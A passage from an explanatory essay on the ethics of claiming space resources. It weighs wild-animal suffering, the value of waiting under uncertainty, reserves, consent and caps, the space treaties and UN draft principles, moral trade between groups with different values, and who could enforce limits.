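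He would weigh the risks and benefits of each project on each world instead of imposing absolute bans. Some existing rules resemble this. NASA, for example, allows fewer than 500,000 bacterial spores on hardware that lands on Mars, and requires a mission to Europa to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of introducing Earth life to a habitable environment.

Under case-by-case judgement, a committee could approve the mining of every asteroid, one at a time and for good reasons, without anyone ever deciding that people should mine them all. The one-eighth principle prevents this by limiting the total, but it doesn't determine which asteroids to spare. Neither approach supports taking everything first and choosing a purpose afterwards. Doing so would intrude on the Solar System if it is a wilderness. Even if it is a place to build, taking everything first would destroy parts of it before anyone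 had planned what to build.

### When concern for animals favours intervention

All of these writers assume that leaving living things alone is at least kind to them, but some people who care deeply about animals disagree.

Suppose a pair of frogs in the marsh produces 2,000 eggs over their lives. If the number of frogs stays the same, on average two of the offspring survive to replace their parents and the other 1,998 die young. If young frogs can suffer, the marsh may contain far more misery than a visitor would notice. Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, makes this point about plans to create ecosystems on other planets. He argues that their supporters imagine green landscapes and rarely consider how many animals would starve, fall ill or be eaten. Someone who shares his concern might want people to manage the marsh closely, or might even welcome the company's draining it. A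 conservationist would be appalled by this, and would also cite concern for the animals.

In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) found the same conflict over directed panspermia, deliberately sending life to other planets. People who value life as such have reason to support it, because it would make life more abundant and protect it against extinction on Earth. But sentient animals might evolve and suffer on an enormous scale, so people who care about welfare have reason to fear it. Koberlein reports in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the pair concluded people should not attempt it for now. In a popular summary, *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg suggests waiting for better answers about how to weigh the suffering and happiness of very different creatures, though he adds that people cannot wait too long.

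Tomasik extended the worry to expansion in general. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he estimated a roughly 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduced. This estimate is his own judgement and covers only suffering, so someone could agree with it and still expect most future lives to be happy.

Tomasik described several ways that expansion into space could cause suffering. Settlers might spread wild animals to new planets. Scientists might run detailed simulations of evolution, and AI systems might simulate wars to plan for them. The creatures in these simulations might feel pain. Programs that run mines and factories may learn from signals resembling reward and punishment, and Tomasik thinks some of these signals could be similar enough to animal pain to count as suffering. He also expected that the largest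 source of suffering might be something nobody has thought of yet.

Space colonisation could also reduce suffering. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help animals on other planets. Tomasik liked the idea but pointed out that nobody has found any such animals, that they might not be sentient, and that environmentalists would probably want to leave them alone.

He also argued that the harm could easily exceed the good, because living things on a planet use very little of their star's energy. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A civilisation that captured 1% of it would have about 20 million times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Even if each unit of energy supported only a thousandth as much suffering as it does in nature, total suffering would be 20,000 times as great. The calculation holds only if suffering grows with energy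 use, and a careful civilisation might design its machines so that it does not.

Even people who care only about reducing suffering might want humans to expand into other galaxies if crueller aliens would otherwise take them. Tomasik tested this argument by supposing that the aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and humane humans would cause 0.5. Expansion then reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would come is above 50%. But human expansion might not stay humane. If there is an even chance that it ends up as bad as the aliens', it causes 0.75 units on average, and the chance of aliens has to be above 75%. Tomasik found it hard to be that confident that aliens would come.

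Readers raised similar fears under Shulman's post about the Eudaimonians and the Locusts. One worried that people might fill their private utopias with real victims, such as simulated wildlife or characters in violent games, and had found most people indifferent to this. Shulman expected the trend against cruelty to continue, and suggested that programs could act out pain while enjoying the performance. He also suggested that a passionate minority could pay to create enough happiness to outweigh any remaining suffering, much as people buy carbon offsets. The reader later admitted that they might have been too pessimistic.

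The offsets would do nothing for the victim, and they would not change Tomasik's estimate, which leaves happiness out.

Tomasik preferred a bargain in which others colonise space but take stronger precautions against suffering. He thought that trying to stop colonisation would almost certainly fail and would make enemies of potential allies.

### Who would speak for them later

Bargaining can protect victims only if someone who cares about them has something to offer. Animals cannot take part in a later debate about values, so they depend on human advocates. Tomasik fears that concern for the powerless will fade, because powerful agents gain little from it. He also doubts the argument that expanding keeps options open. He thinks people who discovered a vast new source of computing power would probably use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

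If a company drains a marsh, people may decide a century later that it was wrong, but the marsh's otters will be dead. On Mars, people may never learn that there was anything to regret. If bacteria from Earth wipe out the native life in a brine pool before anyone samples it, later philosophers will wrongly think that Mars was always lifeless. This is a particular problem for Schwitzgebel's suggestion, in reply to Merriam, that things are valuable if well-informed people would come to value them after long reflection. People cannot be well informed about life that disappeared before anyone noticed it.

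An advocate of acquiring first could offer to record everything before work begins, by scanning a canyon, storing the DNA of every species in a marsh and taking samples from a pool. These records would be worth making, and later generations might even use them to bring back lost species. But a stored genome is no use to the animal it came from, and somebody would still have to search Mars thoroughly for life before taking any of it.

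Expansion would also add new participants to the debate, and most of them would probably approve of expansion, like the AI systems in the poll that Habryka's commenter imagined. A program that suffers while steering a probe could object only if its designers had given it a way to.

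## Whether holding back is more neutral, and acquisition under limits

Advocates of acquiring first can answer many of the objections by arguing that holding back is also a choice about values, because whatever a scrupulous group leaves goes to the next group, which probably has fewer scruples. If one company decides not to drain the marsh, the otters are safe only until another company drains it. A rule that made everyone hold back would not be neutral either, because people who value wilderness would get what they want, while people with a proportional view would lose most of what they hoped for. It would also preserve today's shares, which suits people who already own a lot.

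The reply doesn't work against everyone. A monk who has vowed poverty keeps his vow even if somebody else takes the fortune he refused, because the vow covers only his own actions. But critics who care about what happens to the marsh have to accept that restraint is not neutral in its effects. They can still argue that holding back for a while usually does less harm to the views it disfavours, and that people can more easily make up for that harm. Whether they are right depends on what people expect to learn and on who else wants the marsh.

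### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when its worth is uncertain and development cannot be undone. If people will learn more later, preserving it for now has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it applies even to people who do not mind risk.

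Suppose a group could mine the ice in a lunar crater. Mining would yield 4 in the first period and 10 in the second, which covers all later time. It would also destroy layers of ice that took billions of years to form, and the group has not decided whether it cares about them. The group thinks there is a 40% chance that, on reflection, it will value the untouched crater at 30, and a 60% chance that it will place no value on it. It will know which by the start of the second period.

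| | If it comes to value the ice (40%) | If it does not (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine now | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Preserve for ever | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| Wait, then choose | 30 | 10 | 18 |

A group that ignored the chance to learn would compare 14 for mining with 12 for preserving the crater, and start mining. Waiting is better than either, because the group can still mine later but can never put the ice back. Waiting beats mining whenever the chance that the group will come to value the ice is above 20%, while preserving the crater forever beats mining only if that chance is above about 47%.

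The group loses 4 if it waits and turns out not to care about the ice, but 16 if it mines at once and turns out to care. Neither policy is neutral in effect, but waiting comes closer in this example.

The result depends on how long reflection takes. If the group needed two periods to decide and lost 4 in each, mining at once would yield 18 and the two policies would tie. With any longer delay, mining at once would be better. People who need the water soon therefore have a good reason not to spend centuries reflecting on their values first. The case for waiting is stronger for distant galaxies, because Bostrom's argument gives even utilitarians a reason to accept a very long delay if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

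### When a rival might take it

Now suppose a rival may seize the crater during the first period and leave the group with nothing. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting is worth 18 × (1 − *q*), which drops below 14 once *q* is more than about 22%. At a 10% risk, waiting is worth 16.2, so the group should still wait. At 30%, it is worth 12.6, so the group should mine.

The advocate's argument is therefore sound when a rival is likely enough to act. But the group could also guard the crater without mining it. If a guard removes the threat completely, guarding is worth more than mining when it costs less than 4, and more than waiting unguarded when it costs less than 18 × *q*. The group should therefore pay up to 4 for a guard at a 30% risk, and up to 1.8 at a 10% risk.

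Holding a place and using it are separate decisions, and a rival gives the group a reason only to hold it. The advocate can rightly point out that the group needs money for guards, but this justifies only as much mining as the guards require. Suppose the group has five such craters, all under threat, and guarding each one costs 1. Mining one crater yields 4 in the first period, enough to guard the other four. The group's total is then 82, compared with 70 if it mines all five.

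Gathering flexible influence usually means converting things into it, even though the acquire-first strategy sounds like advice to hold things and an advocate might happily accept guarding them. The town turned its forest into $10 million, for example, and Hanson's colonists turn their stars into seeds.

Guarding the crater isn't neutral either. A fence keeps out shepherds as well as miners, and it offends anyone who thinks the crater should have no owner. Neighbours also can't tell whether the group is protecting the crater or saving it for its own use. The group could reassure them by giving the crater to a trustee who may keep others out but has no right to mine, though someone would then have to check that the trustee kept to those terms.

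The size of the threat depends partly on what groups believe about each other. Imagine two groups with one crater each. If each expects the other to follow the acquire-first strategy, each may put the risk of a seizure above 22% and mine immediately. Both then end up with 14 when they could have had 18. Advising everyone to gather as much as possible therefore helps create the risk of seizure that justifies the advice.

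An audience member at the talk "Can goodness compete?" worried that a civilisation that limited competition at home would lose to power-seeking aliens. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose if it met them, but he guesses that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach. If so, all the rivals will come from Earth, and they can negotiate before any of them leaves.

### Reserves, consent and caps

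The simplest thing for them to agree on is a list of places that nobody may use. The one-eighth principle would reserve most of the Solar System. A reserve can also be small and strict. Elvis and Milligan describe Cockell and Horneck's proposal for parks on Mars, where visitors would sterilise the outside of their suits and vehicles, keep to set routes, and leave no waste or spacecraft parts behind.

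Reserves address the objection that acquisition destroys irreplaceable things. They work best if people set them up early, but then people must choose them before the long reflection, and may protect a beautiful canyon while giving up a dull plain they would later have valued more. Reserving a large share of everything reduces this risk because more places stay intact in case people change their minds about them.

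Elvis and Milligan also propose a more general rule, that people should not expand beyond the point where a later generation could still safely carry out an emergency slowdown. Anyone who plans to decide later should find this hard to reject, because a later decision to stop is useless if the economy has grown in a way that makes stopping impossible.

A reserve can displace people just as a mine can. Elvis and Milligan distance their idea from the notion of wilderness as "what remains once indigenous peoples have been cleared from the land". If a government turned the hillside where the forty families graze their sheep into a park, the families would still lose their pasture.

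An agreement would protect people like them only if it required the consent of those affected. This requirement answers the objection about displacement better than any other limit, and courts already enforce it for people who have a recognised title to their land. But a right to refuse can block projects that everyone could have gained from. Suppose a railway would gain $1 million by crossing forty farms, and each farmer would be content with $15,000, so that a fair deal would cost $600,000. If every farmer can stop the railway and each holds out for $50,000, the total rises to $2 million, which is more than the railway would gain, so it isn't built and the farmers receive nothing.

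Requiring only compensation, not consent, avoids the deadlock, but somebody else then decides what each farm is worth to its owner. A sensible compromise might require consent for taking people's homes or livelihoods and only compensation for smaller losses. Neither rule protects otters, people not yet born, or a crater where nobody lives.

Consent also can't prevent one group from outgrowing all the others through fair purchases. That would require a cap on what each group may hold. Suppose a hundred groups agree that none may own more than 2% of all resources. No alliance of fewer than 26 could then own a majority. If the two farming cooperatives lived under such a cap, the faster one would eventually have to stop growing, and the members who love birds would keep a real say in what happened next. A lower cap would also give small communities less to fear from their neighbours, and so less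 reason to arm themselves.

But a cap on each group's share does not limit the total. Fifty groups with 2% each could still use up the whole universe. Someone with a proportional view might readily accept such a cap if the other holders used their shares well, but someone who wants most stars left alone would gain very little. A group can also easily evade a cap by splitting into ten companies that secretly work together.

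### Owning the Moon in common

People can agree that nobody may own a place at all, instead of limiting how much each party owns. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids any country to appropriate the Moon or another celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The treaty still leaves all countries free to explore and use these places.

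So no country can own the crater, but the treaty does not clearly settle who owns the ice once somebody has dug it out. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let their companies own what they extract. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that NASA launched in 2020, support this reading of the treaty. They affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", as quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*. Oman became the 61st country to sign in January 2026, according to *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (Ukraine's Space Center, 2026).

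On that reading, the crater stays common while the ice belongs to whoever takes it first, much like Locke's acorns. The ban on owning territory means later visitors can still enter the crater, but the ice may be gone by then. Such a rule does little to slow a race and may even encourage one, because a country cannot secure the ice by claiming the crater and leaving it alone.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. Countries that join promise to set up an international regime for exploiting those resources when this is about to become feasible, and the regime is supposed to share the benefits equitably. This addresses the complaint that the first to arrive get everything, but it won't satisfy people who want the Moon left alone, because one of the regime's stated purposes is to expand opportunities for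 using lunar resources.

Few countries accepted even that. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists fewer than 20 parties to the *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*. The United States, Russia and China are not among them, France and India signed without ratifying, and Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. In *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition?*, Fukushima and Akiyama (2026) examined the United Nations' negotiating records and found that the common-heritage clause and the call for a future regime were among the provisions that the talks focused on and that shaped countries' positions.

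A United Nations working group is trying to write principles that more countries could accept. In *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, its chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed (2025), separated the points on which countries broadly seemed to agree from the rest. The agreed points include the existing ban on national appropriation. Countries should also consider the interests of states that cannot yet take part in space mining but may want to later, which gives latecomers weak protection. Miners would have to restore a site to its original condition as far as practicable, though little restoration may be practicable for ice that took billions of years to form.

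Most of the limits that would matter to a critic of acquisition are in the disputed part. It includes proposals to:

- protect places of special scientific, historical or cultural interest, or of special significance for indigenous peoples
- avoid using up all the resources in an area or destroying a whole celestial body
- develop rules for sharing the benefits among all countries, including those that do not mine
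- let a country declare a temporary safety zone around its mining site

The last of these could give a miner something close to ownership if the zone kept being renewed. The disputed part also contains the claim that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) still listed that clause as unresolved after a further draft in October.

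The working group is making slow but steady progress. In April 2026, it planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and hold up to six more meetings, and it hoped to reach consensus by 2027, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

Under the 2025 draft, each country must authorise and supervise its own companies, so enforcement would rest mainly with the countries doing the mining. A country that stands to gain from its companies' mining would also judge whether they had exceeded the limits. One member of the group proposed that countries consider a special international body to make sure everyone complied. Another proposed text would make the principles voluntary and not legally binding.

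### Trades between people with different values

Shared ownership requires everyone to accept the same rule, but people who disagree about values can sometimes do better by each agreeing to something different. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes trades that are possible because the parties hold different moral views. In one, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. Victoria agrees to donate 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a lot, and both think the world is better for it.

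Forethought applied the idea to space. People with common-sense values could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies. Suppose the two groups are equally powerful, the common-sense group cares only about the Milky Way, and without a trade they would split every galaxy evenly. Each group would then get half of what it wants. With the trade, the common-sense group gets everything it wants, and the utilitarians get all but one 20-billionth of what they want.

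A trade like this answers the objection that acquisition serves only people who want more and more. Satisfying satiable views takes few resources, so Forethought recommends giving them a small fraction of the total. People attached to a particular place can also be satisfied with little, if the other side does not need that place.

Trade does much less for people who want opposite things. Suppose one group wants to use as many stars as possible and another wants to leave as many as possible untouched. One group loses every star the other gains, so they can divide the stars, but neither can gain by swapping. They could trade only if they also cared about something else. For example, the second group might care most about worlds with life or unusual landscapes, and the first might be just as happy with dull ones.

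Even people whose aims look alike may have little to trade. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship would serve both gods. Two groups that both want to fill the universe with happy minds could be in the same position if they disagree about what happiness is.

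### Why the bargain should come first

The terms of a trade depend on what each side would get without one. In Ord's account, nobody freely accepts a deal that leaves them worse off by their own standards than no deal. If the utilitarians could take the Milky Way without a deal, the common-sense group would have to accept whatever it was offered, perhaps a single star. So it matters whether people bargain before the race for resources or afterwards, when some have already lost.

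Forethought gives another reason to bargain early instead of acquiring first, which is that people may become harder to satisfy as they get richer. Many people want a comfortable life far more than anything beyond it, so while they are still fairly poor, a deal can give them most of what they care about using few resources. Once they are enormously rich, all their remaining wishes may be for more of something, such as galaxies, and a deal can no longer satisfy them with so little.

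People can agree in advance on arrangements that would suit many of the views they might come to hold, even if, as an advocate could object, they cannot bargain over values they have not yet worked out. For example, a group that doesn't know whether it will want the Milky Way left alone can still agree to keep it as it is until everyone has thought about it. By the reasoning of the crater example, that agreement is worth a good deal to the group.

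The parties also have to trust each other, and Ord separates two problems. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he would not have stopped anyway. For the first problem, Ord suggests that each side could deposit money that it would lose by cheating. The second is harder, because Paul himself may not know what he would have done without the deal. The second problem would also arise if a group with no real interest in the Milky Way announced plans to mine it in the hope that someone would pay it to stop.

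Such an announcement is close to a threat, and Forethought considers threats a serious danger to any future that relies on trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob pays. Either way, he thinks the world is worse than it would have been without her. People with vast resources could make very large threats of this kind. On views that weigh suffering heavily, carrying out a few threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Forethought is unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last.

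The scruples that slow people down in a race may also make them partners others want in a bargain. Ord points out that others can trust someone who thinks it is always wrong to lie or break a promise. People who judge acts only by their results may think it right to cheat if nobody would find out, so they depend more on deposits and penalties to win trust.

None of this helps those with nothing to offer, such as the suffering animals Tomasik discusses. A bargain can also harm outsiders, as when two groups divide a region where a third group lives, so even a trade that pleases both sides would need rules about consent.

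### Who would enforce the limits

Each limit leaves something out, so an agreement that tried to answer most of the objections would have to combine several of them.

| Limit | What it protects best | What it leaves out | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves fixed in advance | Places that nobody could replace | People and places outside the reserve | Governments on Earth; in space, mostly each country for its own companies |
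| Consent or compensation | People in the way | Animals, future people, empty places | Courts, where people's rights are recognised |
| Caps on each holder | Groups that grow slowly | The total amount used | A body stronger than any holder |
| Shared ownership | Latecomers | Views that oppose use altogether | Each country, or an international regime |
| Moral trade | Satiable views and local attachments | Directly opposed views, and those with nothing to offer | The parties themselves, with deposits or contracts |

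Some of these need much less central power than others. Anyone with a good telescope might spot a mine in a reserved crater, so the parties could watch each other. Suppose a group could gain 14 by breaking the rules, and would lose a deposit if the others caught it. If they would catch it nine times in ten, a deposit of 16 is enough to make cheating a loss on average. If they would catch it only half the time, the deposit has to be more than 28.

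Deposits stop working when the prize is large enough. A group that could win control of everything by breaking its word would not care about losing a deposit, and afterwards nobody would be able to collect it. To stop such a group, someone would have to inspect what it was building and be strong enough to intervene before it finished.

Carlsmith discusses enforced limits on space colonisation, reproduction, economic growth, new technology and military power, and calls them "scary stuff". He compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Whoever enforces the limits has to act against groups that have not yet done anything wrong, because it would be too late once they became dangerous.

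He adds that people who call for more control usually imagine their favourite version of it but get a different one. The result might be totalitarian, or merely stagnant and incompetent, like an old guild that keeps out newcomers so its members never have to improve. Even a well-meaning authority would have to foresee conflicts inside itself and stop its own purposes from changing for the worse, while leaving everyone free to learn and experiment, and he is not sure this is possible.

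A milder version of the danger, which Forethought warns about, is that majority rule could ban things that matter enormously to a minority. If most people have satiable views, they might vote for limits that close distant space to everyone, even though settlers there would take nothing the majority wanted. Such a vote would be as partial as the acquire-first strategy, but in the opposite direction.

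Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need considerable constraints on competition, at least for locust-like values. A listener remarked that this sounded like how liberal democracies have restrained capitalism at particular points. Carlsmith agreed that his view was not far from this, and said that the true answer is sometimes boring.

The comparison suggests giving an enforcer narrow powers. A body strong enough to restrain every other group would hold immense influence. If that influence were flexible, whoever controlled the body in a century could decide what to use it for, and every objection to acquiring first would apply to the enforcer. Its founders could reduce the danger by dividing the work among several bodies and giving each as little flexible power as the job allows. For example, one body could inspect rockets and another could ground them, and neither would own rockets.
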